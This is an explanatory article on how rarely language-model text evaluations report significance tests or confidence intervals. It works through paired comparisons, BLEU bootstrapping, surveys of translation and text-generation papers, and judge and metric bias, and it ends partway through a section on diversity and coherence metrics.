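# Averages without error bars: how often language-model text evaluations report significance tests or confidence intervals, and what such reporting would change

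## What an average score shows and what it leaves out

A language model is a program that writes text, such as a translation, a summary, an answer to a question or code, in reply to a prompt. Researchers who want to compare two models usually give both the same prompts, score every output and average the scores. They put the averages in a table with one row per model, often with the best number in each column in bold. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, attributed the bolding to a "highest number is best" mentality and noted that the people who do it do not necessarily test whether the lead could be due to chance. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, still described the field's dominant practice as reporting one accuracy figure per model and declaring the higher one better.

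### How outputs become a row in a table

Questions with a known answer are easy to score. The model picks an option or gives a number, and a script marks it 1 if correct and 0 if not. The average score is the share of correct answers, or accuracy.

Most generated text has no single right answer, so researchers score it in several ways. An automatic metric is a formula that typically measures how many words and phrases an output shares with a human-written reference text. Human raters can grade each output on a scale or choose the better of two. More recently, researchers have used a second language model (an "LLM judge") to grade outputs, often with a rubric, a list of explicit criteria for each score level. *Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI evaluators, recommends checking such a judge against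 human ratings on a representative sample.

Whatever the scoring method, each prompt gets a score, and the table entry is the average of these scores. If the model gets several attempts at each prompt, the evaluator may first average them, take a majority vote, or count the prompt as solved if any attempt succeeds, and these choices measure different abilities.

An average score doesn't show how widely the individual scores spread, how many prompts there were, or which ones the model failed. Two models that score 70% may have failed the same 30% of prompts or almost entirely different ones. How much their failures overlap matters a good deal when judging whether one model is better.

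### These prompts, and prompts like these

A descriptive evaluation reports only the scores of the outputs it tested. If it reports that model A scored higher than model B on 500 prompts, that statement is correct without an error bar as long as the scoring and arithmetic are right. The claim that A would score higher than B on similar prompts is about outputs that nobody has generated yet. Inferential statistics use a sample to make claims, with stated uncertainty, about the wider population the sample came from.

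*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on all potential questions similar to them. It reports results for 22 models on three benchmarks (standard test sets). On one of these, a set of hard science questions named GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*. In those pairs, one model did better on the benchmark, but it had too few questions to show that the model would also do better on similar ones.

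Sometimes only performance on the fixed test set matters. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the examples of a driving test whose questions are public and a famous open problem in mathematics, where one success is enough. But most comparisons of generated text are meant to show how systems will perform on new inputs. For example, people choose a summarization system to summarize new articles, not the 500 in the test set.

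One difficulty with the inferential reading is that it needs a population. Miller asks the reader to suppose that the questions came at random from a hypothetical, infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions, but benchmark builders collect or write the questions they can get. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) warn about this kind of assumption, which is easy to state but hard to satisfy or check. As evidence about new prompts, a confidence interval for a benchmark score depends on those prompts resembling the test prompts, and if they don't, the real uncertainty is larger. This is a reason to interpret the interval cautiously, but a poor reason to omit it, since anyone who takes a bare average as evidence about new prompts makes the same assumption without reporting the uncertainty.

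### What can vary

Prompts are the most obvious source of variation. Wang imagines a test of 100 true-or-false questions on which A gets 50 right and B gets 52, and each model gives the same answers on every run. If a model has an even chance of knowing the answer to each question, the number it gets right has a standard deviation of 5, so a lead of 2 could easily come from which questions happened to be on the test. This is called item sampling noise, and rerunning the models on the same 100 questions will never reveal it.

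Scores also vary because language models choose words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. Setting the "temperature", the parameter that controls this randomness, to zero does not fully remove it. The International Network notes that outputs still vary, for instance because of how a provider batches requests. Wang finds that in paired comparisons, the variance due to runs is typically larger than the variance due to questions. Changes in the prompt format or in the script that extracts the answer can also affect the score.

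When a claim is about a training method, variation between training runs matters. Training again from a different random starting point produces a somewhat different model, but a paper that proposes a new method usually tests only one model trained with it. Testing one model per method leaves this variation unmeasured, no matter how many prompts the test includes.

Raters also add noise to an average score. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) attributed 44.7% of the variance in an LLM judge's scores to noise within the same question and the rest to stable differences between questions. Judge noise looks smaller in *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), where regenerating the answers produced 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as rerunning the judges. But that benchmark used a fixed panel of three judge models, which reduces the effect of noise in any one of them. Its figure also excludes the variation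 from using a different panel, which can be larger than the variation between runs. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found that scores differed two to four times as much between judge models as between repeated runs of one judge.

A "±" in a table covers only the sources of variation included in its calculation. If it is calculated from five reruns on the same questions, it reflects generation noise but not how much the score would vary with a different choice of questions.

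### The basic statistical terms

The **standard error** is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it estimates, over repeated samples. For an average, it is the standard deviation of the individual scores divided by the square root of the number of prompts, n. For right-or-wrong scores with an accuracy of p, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts.

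A **confidence interval** is a range built by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. For large samples, the 95% interval is usually the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Greenland and colleagues stress that the 95% describes the method over many uses, since any one interval either contains the true value or doesn't.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) showed that the ordinary standard-error formula usually gives error bars that are too small on tests with fewer than a few hundred items. The formula also assumes that the items are independent, but many tests ask several questions about the same passage. On DROP, a reading test of this kind, Miller computed a standard error of 0.44 points with the ordinary formula and 1.34 points with one that treats each passage as a cluster.

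A **significance test** calculates how often a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise if the systems were equally good. The result is the **p-value**, and researchers conventionally call a difference "significant" when its p-value is 0.05 or less. A p-value of 0.05 does not mean there is a 5% chance that the systems are equal, because the calculation assumes they are equal. A large p-value does not show that they are equal either, since the evaluation may have been too small to detect a difference.

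The **effect size** is how big the difference is, which the p-value does not show. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* (Motulsky, 2014) includes two simulated experiments that both have a p-value of 0.001, so they would look identical if an experimenter reported only the p-values. One, with 135 measurements per group, has a trivial difference of 2 on a base of 100, with an interval from 0.8 to 3.2. The other, with 3 measurements per group, has a large difference of 35, with an interval from 24 to 46.

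**Statistical power** is the chance that a test detects a real difference of a given size. It is best to calculate it before running the evaluation. Under assumptions Miller considers reasonable, detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time takes about 969 independent questions.

In the **bootstrap**, a computer redraws the test items many times with replacement, so that some items appear more than once and others not at all, and recomputes the score each time. The spread of the recomputed scores estimates the uncertainty. Miller considers this unnecessary for a plain average over many items, since the formula is sufficient. The bootstrap is more useful for scores that are not simple averages, such as the metrics that machine translation researchers use.

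### A worked example

Suppose two systems, A and B, each answer the same 500 prompts once, and a rater marks every answer acceptable or not. A gets 360 acceptable answers (72%) and B gets 350 (70%). A typical table would print 72.0 and 70.0, with the 72.0 in bold.

We first treat the two sets of scores as independent samples, which is necessary when only the averages are public. A's standard error is √(0.72 × 0.28/500), or 2.0 points, and B's is √(0.70 × 0.30/500), also about 2.0. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 2.9 points. The gap of 2 points is smaller than its own standard error, and its 95% interval runs from about −3.6 to 7.6 points.

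This throws away information, however. Both systems answered the same prompts, and prompts that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. A **paired comparison** looks at the difference on each prompt. Say the 500 prompts divide up as follows:

| | B acceptable | B not acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **A acceptable** | 320 | 40 |
| **A not acceptable** | 30 | 110 |

Both systems succeeded or both failed on 430 prompts, so the difference on each is 0. It is +1 on the 40 prompts where only A succeeded and −1 on the 30 where only B did. The mean difference is 10/500, the same 2 points as before. Its variance is 70/500 − 0.02², or 0.1396, which gives a standard error of √(0.1396/500), about 1.7 points. The 95% interval now runs from about −1.3 to 5.3, which is much narrower without any extra prompts but still includes zero.

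McNemar's test, which Chandrahas's software offers for paired right-or-wrong scores, leads to the same conclusion more intuitively. It excludes the 430 ties and tests whether a 40–30 split on the other 70 prompts would be surprising if the systems were equally good. In that case, each of those prompts would be a fair coin toss, and 70 tosses come out at least as lopsided as 40–30 about 28% of the time.

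If the test used 5,000 prompts and all the rates stayed the same, A alone would succeed on 400 and B alone on 300. The table would still show averages of 72.0 and 70.0.

| Analysis | Prompts | Gap (points) | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | 500 | 2.0 | 2.9 | −3.6 to 7.6 |
| Paired | 500 | 2.0 | 1.7 | −1.3 to 5.3 |
| Paired | 5,000 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 to 3.0 |

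With 5,000 prompts, the evidence that A is better is strong. With 500, the data are compatible with both a 5-point lead for A and a 1-point lead for B, so they show neither that A is better nor that the two are the same. If A's true advantage were exactly 2 points, a paired test on 500 prompts would detect it only about 22% of the time, and reaching 80% power would take roughly 2,700 prompts.

The paired standard error here includes some generation noise, since each system produced one fresh output per prompt. It does not measure how much the result would vary if someone retrained A or hired a different rater.

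Reporting uncertainty can also reverse the impression that a table gives. In a comparison invented by Miller, a model named Galleon beats another named Dreadnought by 2.5 points on a mathematics test but loses by 3.1 on a coding test and 2.7 on a multilingual one. Dreadnought looks better because it wins two of the three tests. But the coding test has only 164 questions, and the multilingual test's 2,500 questions are really 250 questions in different languages. Only Galleon's win has a paired confidence interval that excludes zero.

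### Reading error bars

Error bars improve on a bare average if the reader knows what they show. Many extend one standard error on each side of the average. In large samples, such a bar is a confidence interval with only about 68% coverage, and Motulsky notes that with three measurements coverage drops to 58%. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, found that when AI companies plot error bars, they mostly use one-standard-error bars, often without a clear label. Doubling the bar's length gives roughly a 95% interval.

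People tend to compare error bars by checking whether they overlap, but this does not settle whether two systems differ. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* describes informal polls in which a large majority of scientists took overlapping bars to mean that the methods were equivalent. The overlap rule in effect adds the two uncertainties directly. For independent samples, the squares of the uncertainties add, so if two bars are equally long, the bar for the difference is about 1.4 times as long as either, not twice as long. Greenland and colleagues give two 95% intervals, 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84, that overlap even though the test for a difference gives p = 0.03.

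In the 5,000-prompt example, the 95% intervals for A (70.8 to 73.2) and B (68.7 to 71.3) also overlap, but the interval for the difference between A's and B's scores is well above zero.

Bars of one standard error can make a difference look more certain than it is. When two such bars of equal length just fail to touch, the p-value for independent samples is about 0.16, which is weak evidence of a difference. When two 95% intervals don't overlap, the difference between independent samples is significant at the 5% level, but it can also be significant when they do overlap.

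With paired data, error bars on separate systems cannot show how often the systems succeed on the same items. Wang points out that no single error bar per model works for every comparison in a list. Reporting the difference itself, with its own interval, avoids this problem. In the example, this could be written as "A minus B: 2.0 points, 95% interval −1.3 to 5.3, n = 500", which takes about as much space as the two averages.

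### What inference cannot repair

All of this concerns random error, which shrinks as the sample grows. A biased metric also has error that a larger sample doesn't reduce. LLM judges, for example, tend to favor answers in a certain position, longer answers, and their own output, according to earlier work reviewed in *MARO (2026)*. Suppose the rater in the worked example is such a judge, and its preference for longer answers adds 3 points to A's score relative to B's. B is then actually ahead by 1 point. The 5,000-prompt interval for A's lead, 1.0 to 3.0, excludes the true difference, and 50,000 prompts would give a narrower interval around the same wrong estimate.

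A judge model's bias is less harmful when it raises every system's score by the same amount, because it then cancels out of the difference between two systems scored by that judge. It does not cancel when a reader compares scores from papers that used different judges. On MÖVE's measure of faithfulness, one judge model gave an average of 0.898 and another 0.823 for the same outputs. Favoritism toward one system's style does not cancel even when the same judge scores both systems.

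Leaked test data has a similar effect. If the test questions, or close copies, were in a model's training data, the model may score higher on them than on unseen questions. Bootstrapping the leaked questions doesn't remove this advantage, because every resample consists of questions the model has already seen. People have to prevent the problem earlier, when they build and guard the test. NIST's evaluation program, announced in July 2026, keeps its datasets hidden from model developers for this reason, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

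The test may also measure the wrong thing. The International Network warns that automating grading creates pressure to measure whatever a machine can score easily, so that a convenient proxy replaces the quality of interest. A company choosing a model to answer customers' letters could compare two candidates on 10,000 multiple-choice grammar questions, get a paired confidence interval half a point wide, and still not know which one writes better letters.

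## Machine translation papers, 2010 to 2020

Machine translation is a convenient field for counting significance tests. Nearly all its papers report the same automatic metric, BLEU, and since 2004 researchers have had a published method for testing whether a difference in BLEU could come from the choice of test sentences.

### Why BLEU has no simple standard error

BLEU measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human reference translation. A script counts the single words, pairs, triples and runs of four words in a system's output and computes what share of each also occurs in the reference. These four shares are the precisions p₁ to p₄, and in its usual form the score is

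BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 when the output is at least as long as the reference and drops quickly when the output is shorter. *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation* (Koehn, 2004) gives the example of a Spanish-to-English system that matched 62.6% of single words but only 14.7% of four-word runs, and had a BLEU score of 28.9 out of 100.

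The script pools these counts over the whole test set before it divides. If one sentence has 8 matching words out of 10 and another has 10 out of 40, the average of the two precisions is 52.5%, but the pooled precision is 18 out of 50, or 36%. Averaging separate sentence scores would not work well, because many sentences contain no matching four-word run, which makes p₄ and therefore the whole product zero.

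BLEU is therefore not the mean of any set of sentence scores, and there is nothing to put into the ordinary standard-error formula.

### Koehn's paired bootstrap

Koehn got around this with the bootstrap, which needs only a way to recompute the score on a redrawn test set. To compare systems A and B:

1. Translate the test set, say 300 sentences, once with each system.
2. Draw 300 sentences from those 300 at random, with replacement.
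3. Compute BLEU for A and for B on this virtual test set, using the same drawn sentences for both.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 1,000 times and count how often each system scores higher.
5. If one system wins at least 95% of the time, conclude that it is better at the 95% level.

A script can store each sentence's match counts and lengths and add them up for the sentences it draws, so nothing has to be translated again. Step 3 makes the method paired, since a draw with many hard sentences lowers both scores.

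Koehn checked the method on pairs of systems whose true order was known. He trained one translation method on parliamentary debates in ten languages, producing ten systems that translated into English. He treated their scores on the same 30,000 sentences as the truth, then divided those sentences into small test sets and ran the paired bootstrap on each. The table shows, for four of his nine pairs, the share of test sets on which the bootstrap reached a conclusion at the 95% level.

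| Pair (better system first) | True gap in BLEU | 100 sentences | 300 | 600 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish, German | 4.3 | 85% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Spanish, Danish | 2.0 | 31% | 65% | 96% | 100% |
| Spanish, Portuguese | 1.5 | 33% (1% wrong) | 60% | 84% | 100% |
| Portuguese, Danish | 0.5 | 7% (2% wrong) | 12% (1% wrong) | 10% | 30% |

Percentages in brackets are additional test sets on which the bootstrap picked the worse system. The table effectively shows statistical power. In the last row, where the real gap was half a BLEU point, even a test set of 3,000 sentences was enough to detect it only 30% of the time.

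The last row also shows why a 95% level does not mean that 95% of the conclusions are right. With 100 sentences, the bootstrap produced a conclusion about Portuguese and Danish on 9% of the test sets, and about two in nine of those conclusions were wrong. Koehn suspected that 100 sentences might be too few. Over all his comparisons, the method was slightly conservative. A system that scored higher in 90% to 94.9% of the draws was the better one 95% of the time.

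The Spanish system's BLEU ranged from 21 to 37 on blocks of 300 consecutive sentences, but only from 27 to 31 when Koehn took the 300 sentences from all over the collection. Neighboring sentences share a topic and a speaker, so they tend to be similar in difficulty. Resampling them as if they were independent understates the uncertainty.

### How large a gain has to be

Many researchers skipped significance tests and went by the size of the gain. A common rule of thumb was that a gain becomes significant at roughly half a BLEU point. Berg-Kirkpatrick, Burkett and Klein (2012), in *An Empirical Investigation of Statistical Significance in NLP*, examined whether rules like this are reliable. For translation, they ran a paired bootstrap on pairs of systems, using the outputs of 31 systems from the 2010 round of WMT, a yearly competition in which all participants translate the same texts. The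 test set had 2,034 German sentences.

Larger gains tended to have smaller p-values, following a fairly regular curve. The threshold was the gain that 95% of comparisons with p-values close to 0.05 stayed below. According to notes by a reading group at ÚFAL (2013), a computational linguistics institute in Prague, the threshold for translation was 0.37 BLEU for unrelated systems and 0.28 for related ones. Related systems make many of the same mistakes, so the difference between them varies less from sentence to sentence and a smaller gain can be significant. For summarization, with only 48 document collections in the test set, the threshold was 1.10 points of ROUGE, another word-overlap metric.

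So the half-point rule was fairly accurate for that test set. The threshold falls as the test set grows. It also depends on how similar the systems are, which readers usually can't tell from a table of scores.

In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) constructed an extreme exception, in which a large BLEU difference was not statistically significant. They replaced the last sentence of a Japanese-to-English system's output with one word repeated 10,000 times. Because BLEU pools counts across sentences, this lowered the score from 25.5 to 18.7. The paired bootstrap still found no significant difference, because it resamples sentences with replacement and about 37% of the samples miss the last sentence, which makes the two outputs identical. The 6.8-point gap depended on a single sentence, so it was poor evidence about other sentences.

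Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues also used parsers, programs that analyze grammar, to measure how often a result near p = 0.05 favored the better system. They treated the Brown corpus, a collection of 24,000 English sentences, as the whole population and drew test sets of 1,600 sentences from it. Of 942 results with p-values between 0.04 and 0.06, 869 (92%) favored the parser that was better on the full collection.

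Significance on one test set was a weaker guide to results on text from a different source. One study compared pairs of parsers on one section of a *Wall Street Journal* collection and took the pairs with p-values near 0.05. The winner also won on two other sections of the same newspaper in 83% and 71% of cases, but on the Brown corpus, which covers other kinds of writing, it won only 48% of the time. P-values had to be below 0.00125 before they predicted the Brown result reasonably well. The exact numbers would be different for translation, but the bootstrap has the same limit in any field, since it redraws only the sentences already in the test set. O'Connor's lecture slides on this work, *Statistical Testing in NLP (II)* (2018), added problems that a p-value doesn't cover, including tuning a system on the test set and reusing one test set over many papers.

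### How many papers ran a test

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Testing Statistical Significance in Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2018) reviews all 196 long papers from the 2017 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main conference, and the 37 papers in that year's volume of the association's journal, TACL. The review keeps only papers that compared at least two methods experimentally.

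| | ACL 2017 | TACL 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental papers | 180 | 33 |
| Reported a significance test | 63 (35%) | 18 (55%) |
| Of these, did not name the test | 21 | 3 |
| Of these, used an unsuitable test | 6 | 0 |
| Corrected for multiple comparisons, of those that should have | 3 of 110 | 4 of 19 |

The most common test in the conference papers was the t-test, which 17 of them used. Dror and colleagues counted a t-test as unsuitable when the metric was not an average, as is the case with BLEU. The last row covers papers that used several datasets. Almost none of them adjusted for running multiple tests, although someone who runs twenty tests on equally good systems should expect about one "significant" result by chance. Dror and colleagues also found many papers that used "significant" to mean large or important, so searching for the word would overcount significance tests.

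These figures cover the whole field, including parsing and classification. Only 26 of the ACL papers used BLEU, so the 35% rate is not specific to translation or to generated text in general.

Marie and colleagues searched the titles of papers at the ACL and its sister conferences from 2010 to 2020 for "MT" or "translation" and kept the 769 that compared the quality of at least two systems. For each paper, they recorded which metrics it used and whether it included a human evaluation, tested the difference between metric scores for statistical significance, used a standard scoring tool, or copied scores from earlier work. If a paper copied scores, they also recorded whether the compared systems used the same data.

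The share of papers with a significance test peaked at 65.0% in 2011 (26 of 40 papers), the year with the smallest sample. It fell sharply from 2016.

The coding rules could make the figures too high or too low. A paper that ran a test without mentioning it counted as a "no". A paper that tested one comparison out of twenty counted as a "yes", so even in 2011 the share of individual comparisons with a test was probably well below 65%. The question covered only metric scores, so a paper that tested only its human ratings would not have counted.

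The rest of the survey makes the fall look worse. BLEU appeared in 98.8% of the papers, and 74.3% used it with no other metric and no human evaluation. In 2019 and 2020, that share was 82.1%. Researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics over the decade, but 89% of them were never used in any other paper at the survey's conferences. So the typical translation paper of 2020 based its claim on a difference in one metric and did not check whether the difference would hold on a new set of sentences.

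A significance test would not have made every such paper's conclusion reliable. In the 2020 round of WMT, a system from NiuTrans beat one from Tohoku, AIP and NTT by 26.6 to 25.5 BLEU on Japanese to English, and Marie and colleagues found the difference significant. The Tohoku system scored higher on chrF, which counts matching character sequences, but that difference was not significant. Human raters ranked the Tohoku system first.

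### Copied scores

Before 2015, translation papers rarely copied a rival system's score from an earlier publication. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% did. Copying the score avoids rebuilding the rival system, but it makes a paired test impossible. The paired bootstrap recomputes both systems' scores on every resample of the test set, so it needs the rival's translation of each sentence, whereas a published BLEU score is one number for the whole test set.

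A reader can't work out even an unpaired standard error from a copied BLEU score, though they could from an accuracy figure and the number of questions.

Copying scores probably explains only part of the fall in significance testing. A paper that copied one rival's score could still run a significance test against its own baseline, and Marie and colleagues would have counted that paper as reporting a test.

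Copied scores may also measure different things, because BLEU depends on how the script splits text into words and whether it ignores capital letters. Marie and colleagues rescored the Tohoku system's output after applying common processing steps to it and to the reference. Lowercasing raised BLEU from 25.5 to 26.9. Splitting the text more aggressively and standardizing the punctuation raised it to 27.8, a gain of 2.3 points, about twice NiuTrans's lead, with no change to the translation. SacreBLEU, a tool released in 2018, standardizes these choices and prints a signature that records them, so scores with the same signature are comparable. Some papers that copied scores still did not use it in 2020, and others compared a SacreBLEU score with one from a different tool.

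Among papers from 2019 and 2020, 38.5% claimed that a method was better after comparing systems trained on different data or on data prepared differently. Marie and colleagues consider this a lower bound, since they left out doubtful cases. To see how much such differences could matter, they trained English-to-German systems that differed only in the maximum sentence length allowed in the training data. With a limit of 120 word pieces the system scored 30.9 BLEU, and with a limit of 60 it scored 26.6. Researchers apply this kind of filter so routinely that they seldom describe it. A bootstrap test could easily show such a 4.3-point difference to be significant, and a reader who didn't know about the filter would attribute it to the new method.

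In 2019 and 2020, 38 papers (17.4%) relied on BLEU alone, ran no significance test, copied scores, did not use SacreBLEU and compared systems trained on different data.

Researchers can fix this with little effort by publishing their system's translations of a public test set, which lets anyone rescore them with any metric and run a paired test. Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues recommended publishing them in *To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021).

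### Significant, but too small to notice

A reasonable objection to counting significance tests is that passing one may not mean much. With enough test sentences, a difference of 0.1 BLEU points becomes statistically significant, even though no reader would notice it. The blog post *Statistical significance testing* (2020) advises translation researchers not to rely too much on such tests and to look for larger gains or, ideally, use human evaluation.

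The objection is correct about what the test measures. If a BLEU difference is significant, the higher-scoring system would probably also score higher on similar sentences. Human judgments are needed to determine whether anyone would prefer its translations.

Kocmi and colleagues, at Microsoft, had an unusually large collection of human judgments, 2.3 million in all, covering 4,380 systems. From 2018 to early 2021, paid bilingual raters had scored about 500 sentences per system on a scale from 0 to 100. The collection included 3,344 pairs of systems that the same raters had scored on the same sentences. For each automatic metric, the researchers computed how often it ranked a pair in the same order as the average human score, both for all pairs and for only those where the metric difference was significant under a paired bootstrap test.

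| Metric | Agreement with people, all pairs | Agreement, significant pairs only | Non-significant pairs that people did tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 83.4% | 95.1% | 17.3% |
| chrF | 75.6% | 85.4% | 27.3% |
| BLEU | 74.6% | 83.4% | 27.4% |

COMET is a neural network trained on human ratings of translations. Trusting every BLEU difference led to the wrong conclusion about one pair in four. Requiring the difference to be statistically significant reduced this to one in six. The significance test therefore provides information about what people prefer, even though it was not designed to.

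The last column shows the drawback of testing BLEU differences for significance. The test found no significant difference in roughly 1,380 of the 3,344 pairs, but human raters saw a significant difference in 378 of these. A researcher who reads "not significant" as "equally good" would have missed all 378.

Switching from BLEU to COMET improved agreement with human raters as much as adding a significance test to BLEU did, and doing both improved it much more. In 203 pairs, raters significantly preferred one system but the other had the higher BLEU score. The median BLEU gap in these pairs was 1.3 points, well above the half-point rule. According to Kocmi and colleagues, *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) found that even when BLEU gaps were 3 to 5 points, human raters saw no significant difference or preferred the lower-scoring system in a quarter of cases.

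People who distrust significance tests often propose requiring a minimum gain in BLEU instead, but this is open to the same objection, that BLEU is a mediocre guide to human preference. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (2024) offers a better way to read the size of a gain. It converts a difference in any metric into the share of system pairs with that difference for which the metric and human raters agree on which system is better. Rescaling one metric to another wouldn't work, because metrics differ in accuracy as well as range.

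The human ratings had sampling error too. Only 1,717 of the 3,344 system pairs, about half, differed significantly in the human scores. Many systems were too close to separate with 500 rated sentences, so some of the metrics' apparent errors must be noise in the ratings.

Kocmi and colleagues also found signs that BLEU had distorted their own choices. In comparisons between old and new versions of a Microsoft system, BLEU agreed with human raters 99.4% of the time, more than any other metric. In comparisons between Microsoft and outside systems, BLEU agreed with raters 90.7% of the time and COMET 98.4%. They think this is because developers had used BLEU to decide which new versions to show raters, and so screened out versions that people would have liked but that scored lower on BLEU. They call the evidence indirect because nobody rated the rejected versions.

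A significance test is best seen as a minimum requirement. There is little reason to believe in a BLEU gain that fails it. When a gain passes, the next things to check are its size and whether human evaluators also find the translations better.

### Translation evaluation in 2025 and 2026

The survey by Marie and colleagues stops in 2020, so its percentages may not describe current papers. Testing has become easier since then because SacreBLEU itself, from version 2.0, includes the paired bootstrap and approximate randomization, a similar test that randomly swaps the two systems' outputs.

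WMT, the competition that supplied many of the outputs above, bases its official ranking on human ratings. In August 2025 its organizers released a provisional ranking from automatic metrics. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) warned that this ranking might favor systems that generate several translations and use a metric to choose among them, and said that the human ranking would replace it. The final evaluation covered 60 systems, 24 of them language models and online services that the organizers had added. According to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), professional annotators rated the output for half of the 30 language pairs. For most of these pairs they used Error Span Annotation, marking each error as minor or major and then giving a score from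 0 to 100.

WMT also makes some allowance for chance when it reports results. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) groups systems into clusters and counts those in the same cluster as tied, which is a more modest claim than a strict ranking from first to last.

For 2026, WMT (2026) planned to have people rate every submitted system except obvious outliers, instead of first using automatic metrics to eliminate the weaker ones. It also planned to show annotators several translations of the same text together. *In the Blind* (2026) describes the resulting data release of 102,060 annotation items for 48 systems. Nearly a fifth of the segment-system pairs have more than one annotation, so researchers can estimate how much of a score is rater noise. In a companion task, WMT ranks automatic metrics by how well they correlate with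 the human scores.

*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested the side-by-side protocol on English-to-Japanese translations from WMT25 and reported 99% confidence intervals from a bootstrap with 10,000 draws. Showing three translations at once cut the average time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds. The average disagreement between two annotators fell from 20.0 points (± 1.1) to 17.0 (± 1.1), a clear improvement. When the same annotator rated the same translation twice, the disagreement was 9.7 (± 1.5) with one translation on screen and 10.5 (± 1.9) with three, which shows no sign of a gain.

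Their table of translation systems, however, gives only averages, from 97 segments. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads Algharb by 80.4 to 80.1 when annotators see one translation at a time, but Algharb leads by 86.2 to 85.4 when they see two. The professional human translation ranks fifth when they see one and third when they see three or four. The table was meant to compare protocols rather than systems, but the averages alone can't show whether these changes in rank are more than noise.

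## Open-ended text generation papers, 2022 to 2024

Open-ended text generation is the task of continuing a prompt that has many good continuations, such as the opening of a story or a news article. Translation researchers can compare an output with a human reference, but that comparison is less useful here, so researchers usually measure several qualities of each text. Much of their work concerns decoding strategies, the rules for choosing each next word from the probabilities a model computes.

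In *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025) surveyed text generation papers on arXiv, where researchers post papers, often before peer review, and counted how many used significance tests, confidence intervals or other inferential statistics. They also proposed a test that compares systems on several qualities at once.

### The count

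| Share of papers | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Used statistical inference | 32.6% | 28.0% |
| No statistical validation | 57.3% | 61.5% |
| Remainder | 10.1% | 10.5% |

In 2024, papers without inferential statistics outnumbered papers with them by more than two to one. The first two rows don't add up to 100%, and Garces Arias and colleagues don't explain the remainder. Papers with no evaluation could account for some of it but probably not most, because 45.2% of papers in 2024 combined automatic and human evaluation and at least 52% used automatic evaluation alone. If these figures cover the same papers, at most about 3% had no evaluation.

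The share of papers using statistical inference fell from 32.6% in 2022 to 28.0% in 2024. The unexplained papers make up a share more than twice as large as that drop, so how they are classified could change the trend. Without them, the share using inference fell by about the same amount, from 36.3% to 31.3%. But if all the unexplained papers from 2024 used inference and none of those from 2022 did, the share would have risen from 32.6% to 38.5%.

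Garces Arias and colleagues do not explain, in the text or the figure caption, how they found the papers, how many there were, or what a paper had to contain to count as using inference. They link to a public repository, but their description of it lists only code, algorithm documentation, evaluation results and data, and does not mention the survey. By contrast, Marie and colleagues published the rules for their count of translation papers, so readers can work out which way those rules might bias it.

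The survey itself compares two percentages without a sample size or confidence interval. If Garces Arias and colleagues classified every relevant paper, the fall of 4.6 points has no sampling error. If they sampled papers from each year, they would have needed about 765 per year for a fall of this size to be significant at the 5% level. With 200 per year, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.6 points, as large as the fall.

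In the published version of October 2025, Garces Arias and colleagues still reported the fall from 32.6% to 28.0% but left out the figures for papers without validation. They added that the server may include papers without peer review, which they had accepted to keep the survey timely. The mix of papers on the server may also have changed between 2022 and 2024, which could lower the share even if no research group changed its habits. The survey is therefore better evidence that the share is roughly three papers in ten than that it declined.

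### Coherence, diversity and perplexity

Garces Arias and colleagues argue that no single score can represent text quality, because the usual metrics reward different things.

Diversity measures how little a text repeats itself. For runs of two, three and four words, a script divides the number of distinct runs by the total number of runs of that length, and multiplies the three ratios. The ten-word text "the dog ran and the dog ran and the dog" has four distinct runs of each length, out of 9 two-word runs, 8 three-word runs and 7 four-word runs. Its diversity is 4/9 × 4/8 × 4/7, or about 0.13. A text that never repeats a pair of adjacent words has a diversity of 1.

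Coherence is the average log-probability that a separate language model, OPT, gives to each word of the continuation, given the prompt and the words so far. Perplexity also comes from word probabilities. It is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(wᵢ | earlier words))

for a text of N words. If a model gives every word a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. Lower values mean that the text is more predictable.

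Coherence and perplexity both favor predictable text, which is often less diverse. A language model can easily predict the tenth repetition of a sentence, so a strategy tuned only for coherence tends to produce loops, a failure researchers call degeneration. A random string of words would have nearly perfect diversity but make no sense.

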